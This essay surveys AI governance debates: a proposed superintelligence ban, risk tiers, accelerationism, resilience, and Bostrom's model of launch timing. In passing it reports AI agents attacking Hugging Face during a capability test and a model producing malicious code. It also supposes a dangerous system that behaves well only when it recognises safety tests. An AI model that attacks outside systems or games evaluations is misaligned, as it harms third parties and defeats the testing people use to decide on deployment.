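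The signatories include Bengio, Hinton and Russell, as well as people who rarely agree with one another. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. The number of signatories later passed 71,000, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō.

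Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of respondents in the institute's polling supported the proposal and 5% preferred the status quo. The institute was campaigning for the proposal, and people give up nothing by agreeing with a short statement, so the poll is weak evidence that they would accept the downsides of a ban.

The statement is narrower than the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause training of all systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mowshowitz, who signed the new statement but not the old letter, reads it as prohibiting anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, at least under present conditions. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, recommends AI tools that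 could help people flourish and solve pressing problems.

### Tools without the dangerous combination

Aguirre gives the most detailed account of what those tools might be. He thinks the worst dangers come from combining three properties, and he defines a strong form of each.

- **Autonomy** is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars have this property.
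- **Generality** is strong if a system has a wide range of uses, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can readily learn new ones. GPT-4 has this property.
- **Intelligence** is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model must do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is intelligent in this sense but not general.

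Aguirre uses these definitions to sort AI into five risk tiers.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, proof of control, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
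| 4 | Also above 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | The same |

Instead of banning third-tier systems outright, Aguirre would require their developers to give the probability of a failure and a sound reason to believe the number. Nobody can now do this for a highly capable general agent. The developer of such an agent would also be liable for any harm it caused, even without being at fault, and the company's executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. Weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for ordinary liability, which would give companies a reason to build tools instead of general agents.

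Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, this proposal would also stop most attempts at human-level AI. MIRI's agreement would too, since it is meant to halt progress before AI can automate AI research.

### Drawing the line before anyone crosses it

A law against superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's critique, points out that a ban on whatever could cause extinction would be useless if courts had to wait for that outcome. The lawyer wants clear thresholds, like those in nuclear treaties that prohibit specific steps towards a weapon.

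Dean Ball, whose lecture on losing control of the economy appears earlier, raised a similar problem with the Statement on Superintelligence. He thought any workable version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to apply. Tegmark's reply is a good defence of signing a statement of principle, but regulators would still need to know what to prohibit. An inspector can check a child's age, whereas nobody can reliably tell halfway through training how capable a model will become.

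A cap on computing operations gives regulators a clear rule, but AI development soon catches up with it. When Aguirre proposed his cap of 10^27 operations in March 2025, no known system had reached it. Nesov estimates in a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27, although the companies have not published their figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the computation used for frontier language models growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a cap set at ten times the computation used for the largest existing model would start to constrain developers after about 17 months.

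Aguirre expected caps on computation to become harder to maintain as chips improved, and would let an international agency lower them. Scher and colleagues chose a much lower threshold because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Their threshold protects better against surprises, but it would also prohibit many harmless models.

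Progress has also blurred Aguirre's other boundary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for long periods without supervision, could do many kinds of task, and were expert hackers, so they were probably already strong in all three of his properties. Aguirre also admits that greatly strengthening one property tends to strengthen the others, so a small change may be enough to turn a passive adviser into an agent. A government that adopted his scheme now would have to restrict systems already in use, which he warns is much harder than preventing their development.

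The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose mainly controls training. They say that once AI can automate much of AI research, more invasive controls on running models would also be needed. AI already speeds up Anthropic's work on its next models, so an agreement that mainly controls training may no longer be enough.

### Who would lift the prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't say who would measure scientific consensus or public support, or how much of either would be enough. Mowshowitz thinks that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that developers should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His standard is more practical, but someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

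Aguirre would let an international agency, acting with the countries that had joined the agreement, raise his cap if developers could offer something like a mathematical proof of safety. Under MIRI's agreement, an executive council would decide whether to lift the restrictions, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting them. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development.

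A small council could act quickly, but its first members would be the two countries with the most to gain from superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing agreements and recommends a different procedure. Countries would limit AI for a fixed period and create an organisation at the start. When the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. It would have years to study the question without having to negotiate during a crisis. But countries would join without knowing what they would later have to prove.

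Whoever decides whether superintelligence is safe will have trouble getting the evidence. The case for a ban rests on the assumption that the worst alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, which the ban would prevent anyone from building. If so, success with weaker models could not show whether the methods would work on superintelligence. Ball raised a related objection, saying he couldn't see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe".

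The most promising reply is the monitored project, which could build slightly stronger systems one at a time, without competitors, and stop when a result didn't match the researchers' predictions. But each step would still carry some risk, so a steward who insisted on certainty could never take one.

### Whether a temporary ban would end

A commenter on Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had met the statement's conditions before people adopted it. If none had, the conditions might amount to a permanent ban. The usual reply is that people could correct their mistakes with those technologies, so nobody needed such strict conditions.

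That reply explains why the standard is high but not how anyone would meet it. Researchers disagree about almost everything in AI safety, and a minority could deny for decades that a consensus existed. An inspection agency might also be slow to declare that its main job was over. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise for people like Ball.

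Yudkowsky and Soares think that roughly eighty more years without superintelligence "might well be enough", noting that humanity has managed nuclear weapons for longer than that. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their agreement allows for a long halt, which world leaders could end early if they decided a shorter one was acceptable.

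The opponents' best answer to the worry that a ban might last too long is that a later generation could repeal it, but nobody could reverse extinction. This assumes that later generations would be free to repeal the ban. Ball fears they might not be, because enforcing it would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian government, but they think continuing the race is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. To limit the authorities enforcing the ban, they would give them narrow powers and have several countries share control.

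### How much medicine tools could deliver

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by refusing to build AGI. He points out in *Engineering the future* that scientists could combine today's general models with specialised systems that are better than any human at one task. AlphaFold needed only about 1/100,000 of the computation used to train GPT-4. Newport similarly notes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that many of the most impressive AI systems owe very little to large language models.

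Medicine is the hardest case for this view. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He would rather give biologists and doctors better tools than create a million digital geniuses to replace them. He also argues that medical advances would be worth little if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society.

How much longer the cures would take depends on what is limiting medical progress. *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an op-ed by an academic whose students use AI to analyse medical data, argues that a lack of intelligence is only one of many barriers to curing cancer. Researchers have not yet made full use of existing AI, and even AlphaFold has not revolutionised drug development.

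AlphaFold's record can support either side. If slow trials and hospital routines are the main obstacles to new cures, superintelligence would not remove them quickly, and a ban would delay few cures. But if scientists struggle to turn many separate predictions into a working drug, an autonomous system that could plan and run the whole project might help far more than another specialised tool. Amodei's medical forecast assumes such a system, and Aguirre's rules would hold it back.

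If a ban began now, doctors and scientists could keep using existing tools, including the general models behind the recent results in mathematics, provided regulators judged those models safe enough to keep running. Aguirre's estimate of what tools could achieve has therefore become more plausible since 2025, but partly because developers kept building the more powerful models he wanted them to avoid.

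## Two cases against central management: faster development and social resilience

Careful developers, regulators and supporters of a ban disagree about who should control advanced AI, but each would give a fairly small group the main say over how it arrives. Some critics object to giving any small group that much control. Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as the market allows, and they fear anyone with the power to slow the work more than the technology itself. Advocates of resilience expect the outcome to depend more on the hospitals, courts, software maintainers and public agencies that have to cope with AI than on the few laboratories that build it.

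### The case for faster development

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is a widely discussed statement of accelerationism, which it defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues that economies can grow only through larger populations, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he considers technology the only lasting source of growth. AI matters most to him because intelligence helps with every other problem, including disease.

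Andreessen concludes that slowing AI causes deaths, and he calls the deaths that a blocked AI system would have prevented "a form of murder". The charge has some force for anyone who expects AI to cure common diseases soon. But Andreessen counts only the deaths caused by delay. He lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology, and never considers how many people faster development might kill. Anyone who gives even a little weight to researchers' estimates of extinction risk has to compare those deaths with the lives AI might save.

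Andreessen also argues that inventors keep very little of the wealth they create. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value. At that rate, if an AI company made $1 billion, other people would gain $49 billion. But this estimate covers gains from past technologies, so it can't be used to predict the losses a new one might impose on people who never bought it.

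Andreessen's argument against planners comes from Hayek. Economic knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and prices combine it better than any central office could. Amodei treats this as a reason to keep regulation flexible, whereas Andreessen treats it as a reason not to put anyone in charge. The argument works well for questions such as which AI products a hospital should buy, because many hospitals can try different ones and drop the failures. It works badly for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because people have to survive a failure to learn from it.

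He also complains that credentialed experts are "unelected, and unaccountable", playing God with other people's lives while suffering none of the consequences. This is a fair challenge to any self-appointed steward, and it applies at least as well to the heads of frontier companies.

Andreessen's position has not changed much since. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a 2023 discussion of the essay with his business partner. Other writers have added the newer argument that experts keep getting AI wrong. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) notes that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected computers to replace radiologists within five years. Forecasters now expect the number of radiologists to grow by about 26% over the coming decades. Hinton says he had not foreseen that cheaper readings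 would lead hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans.

According to the article, if Hinton could be so wrong about a field next to his own, politicians should not ban anything based on shakier guesses. But his mistake was about a profession. He was closer to the truth about the technology, and by his count there are now about a hundred federally approved AI systems for interpreting scans. Arguments about catastrophe depend more on what AI can do than on its effect on hospital employment.

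### Whether competition spreads power

Andreessen believes that markets prevent monopolies, and that anyone with "a positive attitude and a cheap laptop" can contribute to technology. For people who use AI, this is largely right. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Some available models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A small company or a university can therefore work with nearly the best AI without asking a frontier developer's permission, which limits the developers' power.

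Far fewer organisations can build the best models. In early 2025, Amodei counted three to five such companies before DeepSeek joined them, and DeepSeek has struggled to stay among them. Mowshowitz, in *AI #166*, praised the engineering of its V4 model, released in April 2026, but judged that it fell short of the frontier and that a shortage of computing power had forced the company to concentrate on efficiency. Revenue is also concentrated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, records that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July. That income helps them pay for the next generation of models.

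How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast the leaders are improving. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A follower nine months behind would have had less than half the leader's score. In most markets, the follower would lose some customers. But if the leader were using its model to break into networks or design better AI, a nine-month lead might be enough to prevent the follower from catching up.

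A market with so few suppliers is also easy for a government to control. Mowshowitz reports that in April the White House in effect vetoed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Claude Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120, partly because it was concerned that the government itself might not get enough use of the model. Accelerationists can fairly call this the kind of central control they warned about, but it was easy because competition had left the most capable systems with a handful of firms. Spreading that power might require competition law or publicly funded computing, and Andreessen's manifesto leaves little room for either.

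### The argument from rivalry with China

The national version of accelerationism is that a democracy that slows down will lose to a dictatorship that doesn't. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. According to Fraternité's *Le techno-utopisme de l’IA et les menaces apocalyptiques détournent l’attention*, President Trump said on a visit to Ireland in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China in AI and should stay ahead, because whoever wins AI will win. Fraternité also reports that lawmakers have declined to regulate or tax the industry for fear of losing ground to China.

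The argument is strongest if AI turns out to be both decisive and controllable. A country with far better AI could then disable its opponents' networks, and a government that already censors and imprisons its critics could use it to make its rule permanent. Such a government's promise to slow down might be a trick. Accepting a somewhat higher risk of accidents could be reasonable if it kept a dictator from gaining that power.

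How much extra risk is reasonable depends on how the two dangers compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing reduces the chance of China getting decisive AI first from 30% to 20%, but raises the chance of people losing control of AI from 10% to 15%. Because racing reduces the first risk by ten percentage points and increases the second by five, it is worth doing only if a Chinese victory would be at least half as bad as losing control. Many people who fear the Chinese government would still not rate its victory half as bad as human extinction.

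If the American lead is large, the United States can give up some of it for safety and remain ahead. DeepSeek's difficulties suggest that the country has some lead to give up, although Kapoor and Narayanan think that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months. A lead that short is worth racing for only if those months are decisive, and in that case the winner would have very little time to check that its system was safe.

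In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI critic Marcus thinks people have exaggerated the race with China. He thinks warnings that AGI was near helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival, and so encouraged the Pentagon to demand them for surveillance and weapons. Marcus has a poor record of predicting AI capabilities. Todd notes that he dismissed a July 2025 forecast of AI's mathematical progress as "pure fantasy", and AI then made that progress. His political point doesn't depend on that record, because officials will want to control anything they believe will decide wars.

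The national argument works against the free-market one because a president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins everything has a strong reason to tell AI companies what to do. According to Mowshowitz, the administration that restricted access to Mythos was fighting AI laws at the same time, and Google agreed to remove safety barriers from its models whenever the Department of War asked. The state can still direct companies that face no public rules, and the people affected have fewer ways to object than they would under a published law.

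### AI as a normal technology

Advocates of resilience share Andreessen's distrust of central control but not his desire for faster development. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades while people stayed in charge. They offer the comparison as a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

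They predict slow change because a new AI method affects ordinary life only after several steps, each of which takes time. Researchers invent the method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations then rearrange their work. Narayanan points out in his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A product also has to be reliable, its users have to learn it, and laws may have to change. Factories had to reorganise when they switched to electric power, and self-driving cars took decades to develop.

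A faster model does little to shorten most of these delays. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* against both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, because both groups treat capability as what determines AI's effect on society. They criticise others for treating existing institutions as fixed and trying to protect them from AI. They argue that AI will be transformative, that the speed of the transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and that institutions need serious reform to cope. They think too few people hold this view.

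Kapoor and colleagues apply this to medicine. If AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they would ask how to speed up the trials, for example by doing more of the testing on computers, whereas many people conclude only that cures will be slow. This also bears on Andreessen's charge of murder. If trials are the main delay, officials who took a year off the approval of good drugs would save more lives than developers who built the next frontier model a year sooner.

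*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 restatement of their view, separates this economic argument from their safety argument. The safety argument is that people can control AI systems through limits outside the systems, without first aligning them. A reader can accept one argument and doubt the other. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI's economic effects look normal so far but thinks its unpredictable abilities justify keeping some products off the market.

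### Defences across society

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer it to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, since its core techniques are well known. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, governments should spend that time preparing for its arrival. A government that relied on restrictions alone would be very vulnerable when a cheaper training method let people get around them.

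Kapoor and Narayanan accept some rules, but they worry about measures that restrict people before any harm is evident, burden companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Transparency and auditing requirements meet this standard fairly easily, and Kapoor and Narayanan criticize the federal government for not enacting them.

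Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their operating systems and distributing repairs faster. Governments did not restrict computers. Automatic tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether an attacker's plan came from an AI model or a textbook.

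Events in October 2026 partly tested this approach. Fraternité reports that the security company Wiz used AI tools from Google and OpenAI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the web. PHP's developers quickly released a fix. Hacking attempts multiplied once the flaws were public, and the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments temporarily took some official websites offline. Hindustan Times' *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages*, an opinion piece, adds that most of the exposed servers ran versions so old that no official fix existed.

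Defenders found the flaws first, as Kapoor and Narayanan would hope. But finding a flaw doesn't protect a server until the people who run it act. Slow institutions delay society's defences as well as AI's benefits, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't need to wait for organisations to adapt. Slow adoption is therefore much less reassuring about cyberattacks than about sudden job losses.

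Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building, and that society can no longer consistently absorb the resulting shocks. If they are right, slowing AI down could itself protect society. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

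Resilience also needs some central management. The Hindustan Times piece proposes that the government lead an effort to find the weakest points in national infrastructure using frontier models. Computing power is limited, so someone has to decide which systems to examine first. Kapoor and Narayanan want legislators to fund defences and agencies to share warnings, though they admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. Their approach spreads the work among many institutions, but it still relies on a competent government to organise much of it.

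### What adoption and forecasts show

The evidence on adoption mostly favours Narayanan and Kapoor. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, only 37% of 1,719 respondents to a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said that AI contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*.

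In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates two predictions that people often combine. Those who said AI would improve very fast were right, but the growth and job losses that others expected have not appeared. Todd's October 2026 review, in which he compared recent forecasts, including his own, with what happened over 18 months, supports this distinction. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

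| Claim the forecast touches | Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Speed of progress | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Speed of progress | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |
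| Speed of adoption | Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Speed of adoption | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Speed of economic effects | GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The normal-technology view predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so progress in capability does not refute it. The adoption results fit it less well, since AI's share of work tasks was 5.7%, more than 40% higher than most forecasters expected. But that share is still small, and Narayanan and Kapoor would predict the lack of any large effect on GDP or employment. The next few years will be a stronger test of their view, because a share that small can double several times before it changes most jobs.

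Todd's results also undercut accelerationists who cite failed forecasts as a reason not to regulate. Most of the errors he found were underestimates, which give lawmakers a reason to prepare sooner. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) supports the accelerationists, since four of the five famous predictions it had settled by August were wrong. But it tracks the most prominent claims, including Hinton's about radiologists and one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Bold claims about jobs have done badly, while typical forecasts of AI's abilities have been too cautious.

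### Risks that arrive before adoption

The most serious challenge to the normal-technology view concerns AI that improves itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years, recursive self-improvement will produce models capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide replies that AI cannot remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. This is a good reply for medicine, where a better model still has to wait for patients in a trial, but a weaker one for hacking, where a more capable system can act at once on computers that are already connected.

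Kapoor and colleagues now treat self-improvement as something to measure. They argue that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing proofs and programs, but much less on open-ended work. In their first tests, they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that fully automated research had not yet arrived. It is less evidence about how much faster human researchers can work with AI's help, and that speedup could also shorten the time society has to adapt.

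The incidents of July 2026 count directly against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Their guide states that benefits and risks arise when AI is "deployed, not when it is developed", and concludes that people can worry less about how fast capabilities improve. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, before any hospital or business had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better controls would have contained the agents, which fits their view that safety depends on limits outside the model. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code is also a small example of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

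Under either answer, models can still pose risks before they are deployed. A society that relies on resilience therefore still has to supervise the few companies that run the most capable models. Otherwise, it will learn about some of the dangers only when AI agents reach computers outside those companies.

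## How much risk the benefits could justify

People who agree that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone can still disagree about whether to build it. Some may feel that no benefit could justify such a risk, while others may answer that everyone alive today will die anyway unless medicine improves enormously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and the economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), have both tried to calculate how much risk the benefits could justify. Their answers range from zero to 97%, depending mainly on what they count as a benefit and whose lives they include.

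### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this fits better than some critics' comparison to Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for no good reason. A heart patient who refuses a bypass avoids the risk of dying in surgery but faces a small chance of a fatal heart attack every day. Waiting may still make sense if a better surgeon will soon be available.

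The disease in this analogy is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The surgery analogy suits the person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. Bostrom adopts this view for the paper without claiming that it is correct. The analogy suits the impersonal view less well, because the rest of the world carries on when a patient dies in surgery.

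### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

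If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true as long as x is below about 97%. The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If it only raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

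The calculation assumes that everybody gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one in a hundred got it, the limit would be about 25%.

The same arithmetic applies to people who expect equal access but doubt that superintelligence could extend life so far. They would have to put the chance of such an extension below about 1 in 300 before the limit fell to 10%, the median estimate of extinction risk in the latest AI Impacts survey. Because a small chance of a huge gain affects the limit so much, there is good reason to look closely at how the model values 1,400 years of life.

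### When waiting pays

In practice, developers could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. Bostrom's next model includes this option, and the following example is a simplified version of that model.

Let p be the present risk that a launch kills everyone, m the yearly chance that a person dies of something else, and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces p. Assume that life after a successful launch would be so long that the years before it hardly affect the total. Waiting for a year has one benefit and one cost:

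- With probability of about p × r, the extra safety work turns a fatal launch into a successful one.
- With probability of about m × (1 − p), a person dies during the year and misses a launch that would have succeeded.

Waiting pays while the benefit is larger than the cost, which means while p is greater than m / (m + r).

People with 40 years left on average have a yearly chance of dying of about 2.5%. If safety work reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year, waiting improves their odds until the risk falls to 0.025 / 0.125, or 20%. Suppose it starts at 40%. A year's wait then adds 4 percentage points to a person's chance of surviving the launch, while the chance of dying from ordinary causes during that year subtracts 1.5 points. When the risk reaches 20%, the gain and the loss are both 2 points, so there is no reason to wait longer.

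The risk takes about 7 years to fall from 40% to 20%. By then, about 16% of the people alive at the start would have died, and the launch would still have a 20% chance of killing everyone else. Bostrom's full formula, which also counts the years people live before the launch, gives almost the same wait.

Slower safety progress can make it better to launch sooner. If safety work reduced the risk by only 2% a year, waiting would be worthwhile only while the risk was above 56%, so a person facing a 40% risk would be better off with an immediate launch. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because researchers soon finish most of the work. Bostrom finds the longest waits when the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow, but not so slow that waiting achieves nothing.

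In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström points out that Bostrom's results include cases where launching immediately is best despite a 95% risk. This happens when safety work makes no progress, so that waiting would bring more deaths and no extra safety. With a 99% risk, however, the best choice in the same model is to wait about 36 years if safety improves by 1% a year, and never to launch if it doesn't improve. People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore support a long ban even on a purely person-affecting view. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about how likely disaster is.

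### How the assumptions change the answer

The 97% limit treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40 years. Bostrom tests this assumption by first applying a 3% discount rate, so that later years count for less. At that rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 years lived now, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally, he accounts for most people's reluctance to toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, by giving ten more years greater value for someone who has 30 left than for someone who has 1,390.

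The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's results, and the limits follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait from a 20% risk, with safety improving 10% a year | Best wait from a 50% risk, with safety improving 10% a year | Best wait from a 50% risk, with safety improving 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
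| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Also a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Also less value for extra years in a long life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

A discount rate that many economists would consider ordinary cuts the limit by more than half. When safety progress is slow, it also changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting almost 30 years. The 97% limit is therefore not robust. But even the lowest limit in the table is more than four times the researchers' median estimate of extinction risk, so on these assumptions launching is still better than never launching.

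These results are averages, so they would suit some people better than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If governments gave extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, they would launch sooner. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would launch later, because launching early would risk young people's normal lifespans for years of little value.

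Bostrom rejects that view of old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that old people value their lives highly even when they are ill, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

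A more detailed model separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive at the start of that pause, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them.

In one scenario, AGI is available now, and safety work reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. By then the risk has fallen by about half, and waiting longer would reduce it too little to make up for the deaths that occur during the delay.

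In another scenario, AGI would normally take five years, and safety work would make only modest progress in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and developers can choose their speed, the best plan in the model is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

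The approach of building AGI quickly and then pausing relies on AGI being fairly safe before its launch, because the model puts all of AI's danger at that moment. But dangerous behaviour can appear earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a developer following this approach might have taken much of the risk before the pause began. Bostrom acknowledges that the launch may be gradual, but that would make it harder to say when developers should stop and wait.

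The early gains in safety also depend on the system behaving the same way under study as in use. In another version of the model, researchers run repeated tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In one scenario, these tests reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%, although developers wait almost two years longer. But if a dangerous system recognised the tests and behaved well in them, its good results would encourage developers to launch when they should wait.

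### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, the main danger of waiting is that humanity might go extinct from some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic, before superintelligence can help prevent it. The simplified formula still works if m stands for this background risk. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.1% a year. If safety improves by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI falls to about 1%, which takes about 37 years from a starting risk of 40%.

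| Whose lives count | Yearly risk from waiting (m) | Safety progress a year (r) | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5% | 10% | 20% | 7 years |
| People alive now | 2.5% | 2% | 56% | None |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 37 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 21 years |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 106 years |

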